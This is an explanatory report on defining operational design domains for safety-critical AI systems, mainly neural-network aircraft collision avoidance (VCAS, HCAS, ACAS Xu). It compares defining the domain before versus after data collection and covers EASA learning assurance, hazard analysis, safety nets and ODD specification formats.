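# Designing safety into AI systems from the start, and defining their operating domain after the data are collected

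## What an operational design domain is and why the order of work matters

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system, or an AI component inside one, is designed to work safely. Nobody can show that a system whose failure can kill is safe in every situation, so engineers fix the conditions, gather evidence that the system is safe within them, and arrange for it to stop or hand over control outside them. The established practice is to define the ODD first and then collect data to fit it. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have proposed a way to reverse this order by computing the ODD from existing data.

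### An example from collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which detects nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend when one comes too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice using a table that scores each advisory in each possible encounter. The table is too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied such networks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Some of the ACAS X systems were not public at the time, and the pair wrote two open-source stand-ins, VerticalCAS (VCAS) and HorizontalCAS (HCAS), which they describe as "notional examples".

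VCAS takes five inputs: the altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder) relative to one's own, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time left until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second it returns one of nine advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" through "do not climb" to a climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. HCAS has the same purpose but advises turns. Its seven inputs are the intruder's range, bearing and relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time left until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

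The VCAS table covers 36.4 million encounter states. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only intruders in level flight, which let them leave out the intruder's vertical rate. They trained nine small networks that cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and gave the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Many of the remaining disagreements may be harmless, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a wrong advisory could send the pilot towards the intruder.

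The ODD of VCAS states the encounters in which its designers intend it to work, and different authors have defined it differently. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses an ODD to show how to test a whole domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check domains computed from recordings.

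| Input to VCAS | Julian and Kochenderfer | Stefani and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues, *Defining Operational Conditions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±8,000 ft | ±1,500 ft | ±3,000 ft |
| Own vertical rate | ±6,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min | ±3,000 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±6,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min (level flight in the scenarios) | 0 (level flight) |
| Time left | 0–40 s | 0–60 s | 0–40 s |
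| Previous advisory | nine values | nine values | nine values |

An intruder 5,000 feet above is inside the original domain but outside both later ones. The aircraft are the same in all three, and only the conditions the designers take responsibility for have changed. Designers also choose which inputs to include. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), for example, leaves the previous advisory out of the ODD for simplicity. Stefani and colleagues explain that their ranges differ from the original ones because their earlier work used other scenario settings, so existing simulations helped to set the limits.

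### Where the term comes from

The term comes from road vehicles. The engineering association SAE International first issued J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels, in January 2014. That edition widely used the term "driving mode" for types of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many of those uses. One of its examples is a feature that drives the car only in heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways.

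The 2018 edition defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function", and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces this definition. The conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, a standards body for the vehicle industry, contrasts a low-speed shuttle on a predefined urban route among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway chauffeur system that works only on a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. Under the international standard *Road Vehicles*, a fully automated (level 5) car has an unlimited ODD.

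In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the J3016 definition to something smaller than a vehicle, the "AI/ML constituent", which is a bounded set of hardware and software that contains at least one machine-learning model. EASA's ODD covers each parameter's distribution as well as its range, so it includes how often a condition occurs. EASA calls the operating conditions of the whole system the operational domain (OD), which engineers refine into the ODD. Aviation engineers had always recorded operating conditions, but EASA considered their approach too informal for AI-based systems and not detailed enough for the people who select training data.

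In their safety-net study of collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues place the system in European Class C airspace, which is controlled, and assume that both aircraft broadcast their positions. These conditions apply to the whole system and so belong to the OD, while the ranges in the table above apply to the network's inputs and belong to the ODD. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, call the step from the OD to the ODD allocation, in which engineers capture the OD early as requirements and then assign portions of it to each lower layer of the design, down to the model. EASA (2026) has since published a draft third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

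### Ranges and relations

An ODD has two parts, a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as "relative altitude, from 1,500 feet below to 1,500 feet above". The ontology describes how the parameters depend on each other, where the value of one restricts the values another can take or determines whether the other matters.

Stefani and colleagues give a relation of this kind for VCAS. Suppose the intruder flies level and one's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With little time left, an intruder far above is no threat, because the aircraft cannot close the gap. The largest relative altitude that can still lead to a conflict, with time τ remaining, is

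h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

where 100 feet is the vertical threshold for a near collision and 1,500 feet the edge of the domain. At six seconds the limit is 420 feet. At about 26 seconds it reaches 1,500 feet, and from there on the whole altitude range matters. An intruder 1,200 feet above with six seconds left satisfies every range in the taxonomy, yet Stefani and colleagues can drop it from the conditions they need to test.

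This relation was easy to write down because it follows from the motion of two aircraft, but others are harder to define. In *Defining Operational Conditions*, Christensen and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. They judge relations that involve processes as complex as weather "almost impossible to define beforehand". Much of the case for computing a domain from data depends on that judgement. Experts can usually name the parameters and often their ranges, but the relations between them may be visible only in recordings.

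### Training data, safety cases and certification

A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, a collection of examples that an algorithm uses to set the network's internal parameters. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. Developers want the network to generalise, meaning to perform well on inputs outside those examples. EASA's definition of generalisation requires the new inputs to come from the same distribution as the training data. Good test results on intruders in level flight therefore give no assurance about climbing intruders.

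VCAS is an unusually easy case because its table gives the right answer for every state on a fixed grid. In the safety-net study, Christensen and colleagues therefore train and test on the entire table and treat the task as compression. No such table exists for detecting a runway in camera images. Even for VCAS, checking every grid point does not show how the network behaves in real encounters that fall between those points.

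A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The ODD describes that environment. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, lists what the developer of a self-driving vehicle has to demonstrate once the limits are fixed: that the vehicle drives safely inside them, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, if need be by handing control to a human. An omission from the ODD can undermine all three. If low sun dazzles the cameras and the ODD does not mention lighting, the developer may never test the vehicle in low sun.

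Certification is an authority's formal confirmation that a product meets its safety rules. A developer can write a safety case for internal use, but to get certified it must convince an authority outside the company, which will want to know how the ODD was defined as well as what it contains.

### Two orders of work

In the domain-first order, each step draws on the ones before it. The collision-avoidance system is again the example, largely as Christensen and colleagues describe it in the safety-net study.

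1. Hazards. Engineers describe how people will use the system and what could go wrong. Here the system gives last-resort advice, the two aircraft do not coordinate, and the pilot checks that an advisory is safe to fly before following it. The worst outcome is an advisory that leads towards the intruder.
2. Domain. From the intended use and the hazards, engineers derive the OD and then the ODD. For ACAS X they can take many of the ranges from published standards.
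3. Data. The ODD determines what to collect, and also shows what is still missing, since any part of it without examples is a gap.
4. Model. The network gets its parameters from the data and its requirements from the hazards. For VCAS and HCAS the requirement is agreement with the table at every grid point, which is much stricter than a good average score.
5. Tests. The ODD supplies the conditions to try, and the requirements define a failure.

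The data-first order is shorter.

1. Data. Recordings exist before anyone has written an ODD.
2. Domain. Engineers compute the ODD from the region that the recordings occupy.
3. Model. The network learns from the same recordings, or from new data that engineers select with the computed ODD.
4. Tests. The computed ODD supplies the conditions to try.

The data-first order has no separate step for hazards. DLR's kernel-based method gives every condition a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it belongs to the domain. Engineers can account for hazards by labelling some recorded conditions as outside the domain, which forces their scores down. Without such labels, nothing keeps a dangerous condition out. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge in *Defining Operational Conditions* that their domain reflects where the data are dense, so unsafe conditions that occur in the recordings stay inside it,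 and safe conditions that nobody recorded fall outside. If a carmaker computed a domain from the trips of human drivers who often sped in fog, speeding in fog would be part of the domain until somebody labelled it as outside.

The order of work also affects which mistakes are easy to find. Stefani and colleagues compared 1.97 million rows of VCAS data from their earlier simulations with a domain they had specified separately. The rows covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations of conditions that needed a test, or 2.6%. This low coverage is unsurprising, since the simulations were never meant to fill the domain. But if the researchers had defined the domain from those same rows, the comparison would have shown far fewer gaps, because they would have narrowed the domain to fit the data.

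Designers who define the domain before collecting data can still miss requirements, and may have to narrow the domain where data are scarce. Kaakai and colleagues imagine a component for use during take-off, with an ODD that stops at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed on take-off, so if the designers meant to include them, they have missed a requirement and will find out only in operation. The ODD also extends to 1,300 feet below sea level, but there are too few recordings of take-offs that low, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above.

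Developers seldom choose freely to collect data before defining the ODD. Christensen and colleagues name two situations that call for this order: legacy systems and complex environments that have no full analytic description. A system that has run for twenty years may have plenty of recordings but no ODD, because nobody asked for one when it entered service. A company that buys a dataset is in a similar position because the seller decided what to record, perhaps for a different product. Having data does not rule out expert judgement in any of these cases, and the DLR paper presents its method as a supplement to that judgement.

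Should engineers design safety in from the start, or can they establish it afterwards by testing and monitoring? How can they define an operating domain before or after the data are collected? Can a domain defined after data collection support certification?

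## The case for designing safety in from the outset

Safety by design treats safety as a requirement that shapes a system from the first stage of development. The alternative is to build a system that performs well and then make it safe through testing, monitoring and studying its failures. In *Defining Operational Conditions*, Christensen and colleagues call these later measures reactive and accept that they work, but find them slow, expensive and hard to scale. There are four arguments for starting earlier, some better supported than others.

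### Reasons to start early

Accidents can happen even when every component works as its makers intended. Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, describe a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. Engineers had started the software earlier than they should have, to spread the load on the processor. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis, attributes some accidents to unsafe interactions between components, which can occur even when no component has failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) therefore treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that is simple to describe for the whole system but difficult to describe for its parts. A collision-avoidance network can reproduce its table perfectly and still contribute to a collision if the altitude reading arrives late or the pilot responds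 slowly. Tests of the network alone will not find that problem, so somebody has to decide early how quickly the sensor and the pilot must act.

Late changes may also cost more. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while working out the concept, requirements and architecture. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements for projects such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. A fix that costs 1 unit during the requirements phase costs 3 to 8 units during design, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 during operation.

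Fixing problems late may not take more effort when a system is only software. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort of late fixes. They also traced nearly every citation for the supposed rise to one 1981 textbook and its related works. All 171 teams used the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes, so the projects may have been unusually well run. By contrast, *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* followed the industrial development of unmanned aircraft and found that defects took over ten times as much rework to correct if engineers detected them late.

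These results are compatible if hardware accounts for most of the increase. Retraining a network is probably more like changing code, and repeating a flight campaign to collect missing data more like rebuilding an airframe, but none of these studies measured machine learning. In the study of unmanned aircraft, engineers later revised more than half of the decisions they had made in the concept phase, which counts against trying to settle everything at the start.

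Requirements are also a better test when engineers derive them from hazards before seeing any results, because the network could then fail. If a team first sees that its network gives the right advisory 95% of the time and then sets the requirement at 94%, the network could hardly fail, so passing means little.

Research on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, provides an example. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a tool that can prove statements about a network for every input in a region, and used it to check ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system should have. They proved several of these on a limited set of networks. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the same ten properties against the five lookup tables that the networks approximate, and found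 that four fail on at least one table. They leave open whether the error is in those four properties or in the reference system. If somebody had derived the properties from the tables, all ten would have held and nobody would have noticed the conflict.

The last argument is statistical. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall below 0.05, which takes

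n ≈ 3 / p

trials without a single failure. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu, as Katz and colleagues report, used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even a perfect record over that many would only support a failure rate below about two in a million, and only if the simulated encounters resembled real ones. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is about one in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours of flawless testing, or some 340,000 years. After any change to the network, the count strictly starts again.

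Testing therefore needs support from another source of confidence. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes this in Bayesian terms borrowed from the safety researcher Philip Koopman: disciplined engineering gives a strong prior belief that the system is safe, and tests then confirm or refute that belief.

### From hazards to requirements

Much of that discipline consists of hazard analysis. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works backwards from harm. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

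1. List the losses to prevent, then the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. Turn each hazard round into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what enforces each constraint and what feedback they get.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or too short.
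4. Work out why that might happen, revise the design, and repeat.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a delivery drone that flies through a forest. A neural network controls the drone and is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outcomes over millions of attempts. One loss is injury to a person. Flying too close to an obstacle is a hazard that could lead to this loss, so one constraint is that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. If it gets closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

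The second step is harder, because nobody can draw a control structure for the inside of a network. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing) and test the trained network in each phase while adding sensor noise, delayed controls and wind. They then use the results to improve training. If wind upsets the landing, for instance, engineers can train with more varied wind and penalise hard touchdowns. This procedure offers no formal guarantee, and much of it happens after a first version of the network exists, although engineers can write the losses, hazards and constraints before then.

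Evidence that designing safety in from the outset is worth the effort comes mostly from individual cases. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this judgement was made in hindsight. Hong and colleagues report that developers outside traditional safety-critical fields seldom use such hazard analysis methods, which take a lot of time and expertise. With help from a language model, they analysed a simple app that recommends hiking trails and identified 1,159 hazards. They merged these into 50 and designed controls for three.

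### Building safety into the design

Once engineers know about a hazard, they can remove it or control it. Removing it is called inherently safe design. For example, a drone too light and slow to injure anybody needs no system to prevent injuries. Where removal is impractical, engineers can add a safety margin by setting the limit short of the point where harm occurs. The definition of a near mid-air collision includes such a margin, so two aircraft 90 feet apart vertically can count as one even though they have not touched. Engineers can also add a fallback, a simpler component they already trust, which takes over when the complex one may be wrong.

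Safety can also enter the training of the model. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, asks whether to treat it as a loss term, a constraint or an architectural choice. Let L(θ) be the ordinary training error of a network with parameters θ, and V(θ) a measure of how badly it violates a safety requirement. With a loss term, training minimises

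L(θ) + λ V(θ)

where λ sets the price of a violation. With a constraint, it minimises L(θ) while keeping V(θ) ≤ d, for some limit d. A loss term permits a trade: if λ is too low, a drone can earn more by delivering quickly than it loses by brushing past trees. A constraint blocks that trade, but as Senczyszyn and colleagues point out, somebody must have specified the requirement beforehand. Both approaches also estimate V from the conditions in training, so neither says much about a gale that the drone has never met.

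An architectural choice restricts what the system can do, whatever the network has learned. For example, a separate component might override any command that would take the drone within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. This protects against bad training, but not against obstacles the sensors miss.

### A neural network with a safety net

The most fully developed example of the architectural approach comes from collision avoidance. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the neural networks that approximate the ACAS Xu tables and added a "safety net", a small extract of the original table that covers the places where the networks may be wrong.

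They built it before flight by dividing the space of encounters into boxes, with the table's grid points as corners. For each box, verification software worked out every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it. The box passed if

advisories of the network ⊆ advisories of the table

so that the network could never give an advisory there that the table would not. A fast tool called DeepPoly handled the easy boxes. It either proves the property or leaves the box undecided, and slower tools, including Reluplex, then took the undecided ones. Wherever the proof failed, the researchers stored the table's entries. In flight, a check module first looks up whether the current encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, the advisory comes from the table, and otherwise it comes from the network. The network still makes mistakes, but none of them reaches the aircraft.

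The demonstration was limited to fixed speeds for both aircraft and to encounters with no time left before the loss of vertical separation, which gave 304,000 boxes. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), organised the supporting argument for regulators around the industry standard then in preparation.

In their 2026 safety-net study, Christensen and colleagues extended the idea to all time steps of HCAS and VCAS. They compared the network with the table at every grid point instead of using the boxes, and stored each disagreement.

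| Safety net | Networks | Stored table entries | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damour and colleagues, smaller version | 122 MB | 162 kB | Throughout the verified region |
| Christensen and colleagues, HCAS | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | At the grid points |
| Christensen and colleagues, VCAS | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | At the grid points |

The HCAS networks were right at 99.65% of points and the VCAS networks at 97.77%. The VCAS networks were wrong at the remaining 2.23%, roughly 800,000 encounters, which is why the system's stored entries take up so much memory. Both systems would still fit in a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory. A badly trained network makes such a system bigger but no less safe, because the stored entries correct every error.

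However, the guarantee does not cover the continuous space between grid points, which Christensen and colleagues leave to future work. The system rounds an encounter that falls between grid points to the nearest one, whereas the original tables interpolate between neighbours. HCAS and VCAS are also much smaller than the real systems. A single HCAS network covers 53,792 states, while the equivalent part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion.

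Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed. They tested five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues had used. The networks matched the table's advice 92% to 99% of the time when that advice was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when the aircraft had to manoeuvre. An average over all encounters hides this difference, because most encounters need no action.

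Their alternative is a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one yes-or-no condition about the encounter at each step and merges branches that lead to the same results. Many branches merge because neighbouring encounters usually get the same advisory. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and still returns the exact advisory at every grid point. The diagrams leave out the scores behind each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders, but so do the final networks of Christensen and colleagues. The diagrams are closer to inherently safe design because they remove the approximation error that a safety net has to catch.

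### When nobody can write the specification

The safety net and the decision diagram both need a table of right answers, and critics of safety by design can reply that people use machine learning precisely for problems that have no such table. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and if they could, they would not need a network. The international standard ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, reflects this by defining an AI model partly as one that is not "completely defined by human knowledge". *Science of Safe AI* likewise observes that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties, because they typically have no analytical form.

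Nolte and colleagues answer by setting requirements for the system's behaviour and training data, which doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels. In their hypothetical case, an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The analysis shows that the car can fail to meet this goal by driving too fast to brake in time, because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain people. Engineers can correct this by requiring the car to respond to hidden road users and the training data to include labelled hidden areas.

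Some simple arithmetic shows how far such a requirement can go. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = v t + v² / 2a

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², that is about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h. If somebody could step out 12 metres ahead, the car has to be going at something near the lower speed before anyone appears, however good its detector is.

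The reply is only partly successful, because the calculation assumes that the network recognises the pedestrian within half a second, which no hazard analysis can establish. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still lack good methods for deriving a network's required performance from a system-level safety goal. For perception, then, safety by design can specify what the network must achieve and limit the damage when it fails, but evidence that the network meets its target still has to come from data.

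Nolte and colleagues also dispute how much of the difficulty is due to AI. Their position paper, by authors from a university and from companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, separates problems of the open world from problems of the model. Developers of any automated car, even one that runs entirely on hand-written rules, have to define its operating conditions, decide what safe behaviour is, and cope with situations they did not foresee. A rule-based car whose designers forgot about hidden areas would hit the same pedestrian. Machine learning adds a model whose workings engineers cannot inspect, whose output may change sharply after a small change in the input, and whose behaviour depends on whether the dataset was adequate.

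If that is right, the lack of a complete specification is no reason to abandon early safety analysis, since conventional automated cars never had one either. But the first analysis will have gaps, so Nolte and colleagues want developers to record their assumptions about the environment, watch for evidence against them once the cars are on the road, and in severe cases stop operating the fleet until they have fixed the problem.

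## How a domain is specified before data are collected

Engineers who define the domain before collecting data start from the purpose of the whole system and work down to the inputs of one AI component. This procedure is especially detailed in aviation because EASA has set out what it expects from developers at each step.

### From intended use to training data

The procedure is part of what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned activities which show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a machine-learning process. Conventional aircraft development follows a V shape, in which engineers work down from requirements to detailed design, then back up through testing. For components that learn from data, EASA replaces the V with a W. Developers go down and up once to train and check a model, then again to turn the trained model into aircraft software and check that. Components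 without machine learning still follow the V, in parallel.

Developers define the operational design domain (ODD) on the first downward leg of the development process. Suppose a company wants to build a camera system that shows pilots where the runway is.

1. Concept of operations. Developers describe who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios, including scenarios where it works badly. Here, the pilot might follow the display on final approach and look out of the window if it goes blank.
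2. Operational domain. From the scenarios, developers derive the OD of the whole system, such as the types of airport, the weather and the time of day. EASA's objective CO-04 covers both the concept of operations and the OD.
3. Allocation. Developers break the system down into functions and decide which of them a machine-learning model will perform. A network might find the runway in the image while ordinary software draws the display.
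4. ODD. Under objective DA-03, developers list the parameters of the AI component's ODD and trace each one to the OD if it has a counterpart there. Some have none: a pilot would never mention image contrast or the blur from a vibrating camera, but both affect the network. A range in the ODD can be narrower than in the OD if the model performs well enough only in part of it. Occasionally it is wider, because extra training data from beyond the limit can improve the model.
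5. Data requirements. Objective DA-04 covers the quality of the data, including their accuracy, origin and labelling, how completely they represent the intended use, and how independent the training and test sets are.
6. Review. Experts check the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them.
7. Collection. Developers gather data that fit the ODD. If they fall short, they can alter existing images or add simulated ones.

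EASA calls a correct and complete ODD "a prerequisite to an adequate level of quality of the data sets". Nobody can judge whether a dataset is complete without a list of what it should contain. If the ODD leaves out wet runways, a dataset with no wet runways will pass a completeness check. However, EASA expects developers to repeat some steps as they learn more, and its objectives are non-binding guidance.

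### A take-off domain and the points that do not fit

The imaginary take-off component of Kaakai and colleagues shows how a domain can change on the way down. An aircraft's flight envelope consists of the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) at which it may fly. The designers allocate the take-off part of this envelope to an AI component, whose ODD has these ranges:

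0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4

−1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

Because recordings from below sea level are lacking, the model inside the component has a smaller domain than the component itself, starting at sea level. Another part of the component must therefore prevent inputs from below sea level from reaching the model.

If heavy cargo aircraft also use the component, it will operate at speeds up to Mach 0.5. The designers then have to extend the operational design domain (ODD) and collect more data, or restrict the component to lighter aircraft.

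Kaakai and colleagues sort data into six categories by how each point relates to the domain. The categories below are for the model's domain, which runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
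| Corner case, feasible | Two or more parameters at their limits, inside the domain | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Corner case, infeasible | Two or more parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Seems to be inside only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude was 20,000 ft |
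| Novelty | Inside according to the listed parameters, but a missing parameter would put it outside | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

A data point's category depends on which domain it is judged against. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component that contains it, so a test engineer who asks for "all corner cases" has to say which domain they mean.

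Inliers and novelties are the most troublesome because they look like ordinary data. In the inlier example, a scaling error may make the model respond near the ground as if it were at 20,000 feet. Comparing the altitude with an independent source could expose the error. In the novelty example, the designers left out air temperature, which changes the Mach number at a given airspeed, and the model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225. (The example exaggerates the effect of real temperature changes.) A monitor that checks altitude and Mach number will not detect the problem. As Kaakai and colleagues point out, if designers had known how to detect such a point, they would have put the missing parameter in the ODD. The main defence is therefore to search thoroughly for parameters during design.

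In the infeasible corner case, an aircraft is standing still at 15,000 feet. Its speed and altitude are each within the specified range, but no runway is that high. To exclude this case, the designers need a way to express a relation between speed and altitude.

### Ways of writing a domain down

Road-vehicle engineers have done most of the work on formats. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), written for BSI, the British standards body, divided operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. It gave developers a common list of conditions to consider but no format for recording the result. In 2023, the international standard *Road Vehicles* built on this taxonomy and added rules for writing an ODD. BSI (2025) has since turned its own document into guidance on applying that standard.

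Under the international standard, a broad term includes everything below it in the taxonomy, so a developer who includes rainfall without a limit is also responsible for cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the developer has to specify a limit in the ODD, such as 2.5 mm per hour.

The standard also gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. A plain table of ranges cannot express this, because listing speeds from 0 to 70 km/h and rainfall from 0 to 2.5 mm per hour would include driving at 70 km/h in the rain. *Road Vehicles* therefore allows conditional statements (if it rains, the limit is 40 km/h) and limits on duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

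ASAM (2025) has published OpenODD, a machine-readable format in which developers write separate rules that include or exclude conditions. They can store these rules in a spreadsheet or in YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read, and convert between the two. A program can then look for contradictions between rules or check whether the current conditions satisfy them, but it cannot detect a condition that the developers forgot to mention, such as ice.

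Another option is a polytope, a region with flat sides. Engineers describe it with a set of linear inequalities,

A x ≤ b

where x lists the parameter values, and A and b contain the coefficients and limits. In two dimensions this is a polygon. Kaakai and colleagues draw their take-off domains as irregular pentagons, a shape that can leave out the impossible corner where a rectangle would include it. The VCAS relation between relative altitude h (in feet) and time left τ (in seconds) also fits, because its limits are straight lines:

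|h| ≤ 1,500 and |h| ≤ 100 + 53.3 τ

A convex polytope cannot represent the rain rule, because a polytope that contains two points also contains everything on the straight line between them. This vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in the dry and at 40 km/h in 2 mm of rain per hour, so a polytope that allows both would also allow 55 km/h in 1 mm of rain per hour, which the rule forbids. Polytopes can only approximate curved limits, such as a stopping distance that grows with the square of speed, and they have no natural way to represent categories such as types of airspace.

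Micro-ODDs handle the rain rule by dividing the domain into parts, each with its own tests. For example, one covers dry roads up to 70 km/h and another covers rain up to 40 km/h. The idea comes from Philip Koopman and two co-authors, and Kaakai and colleagues consider it the closest to their own. Its drawback is the number of micro-ODDs it can require, since five parameters with three bands each already give 3⁵ = 243.

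The terms also vary in meaning between industries. For carmakers, an ODD usually describes the whole driving system, so it is closer to EASA's OD than to EASA's ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) attributes a confusing growth in terms to the lack of a defined OD and proposes a mathematical model of the OD.

### From a written domain to a safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) completed a safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A neural network checks images for pedestrians, and the car brakes if it is about to hit one.

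The researchers chose a minimal ODD and followed AMLAS, a University of York procedure for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS starts with the safety requirements of the whole system. Developers use these and the ODD to derive requirements for the network, and then requirements for the data. They produce three datasets only after setting these requirements: one for training, one for checks during development and one for final verification, which must not influence training. Once the network passes verification, they test it as part of the whole system inside the ODD.

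The safety case for even this small domain was large, with 34 items of evidence. Borg and colleagues believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not written it, so the procedure seems to work for outsiders. They published the system and the safety case for others to reuse.

The simulator made collecting data, one of the hardest steps, much easier. A team that records real traffic may wait months for the right weather, whereas a team with a simulator can generate any scene it supports. However, Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data particularly limited the validity of their negative examples, which teach the network what is not a pedestrian. Real streets contain statues, posters and coats on hangers that developers may not think to simulate. The researchers themselves judged the evidence to be sufficient, and SMIRK is a demonstrator, not a product seeking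 approval.

### The DLR framework

EASA's objectives let developers choose the method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with five steps: the concept of operations, the OD, a breakdown of functions, the ODD, and the model's inputs and architecture. The work comes from DLR, and Christensen is also the lead author of the method for computing a domain from data.

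The researchers applied the framework to a collision-avoidance system that combines VCAS and HCAS. The system's OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, climbs and descents of up to 5,000 feet per minute, and no more than 0.06 other aircraft per square nautical mile. It excludes all adverse weather.

To get from the OD to the ODD, they asked of each entry whether it matters to the network. VCAS does not need the absolute altitude, only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, and its range follows from the other limits. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at 5,000 feet per minute for the full 60 seconds, the gap between them changes by

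2 × 5,000 ft/min × 1 min = 10,000 ft

so the ODD includes relative altitudes of up to 10,000 feet in either direction. That is wider than the 8,000 feet that Julian and Kochenderfer originally used, and anyone can check where the number came from.

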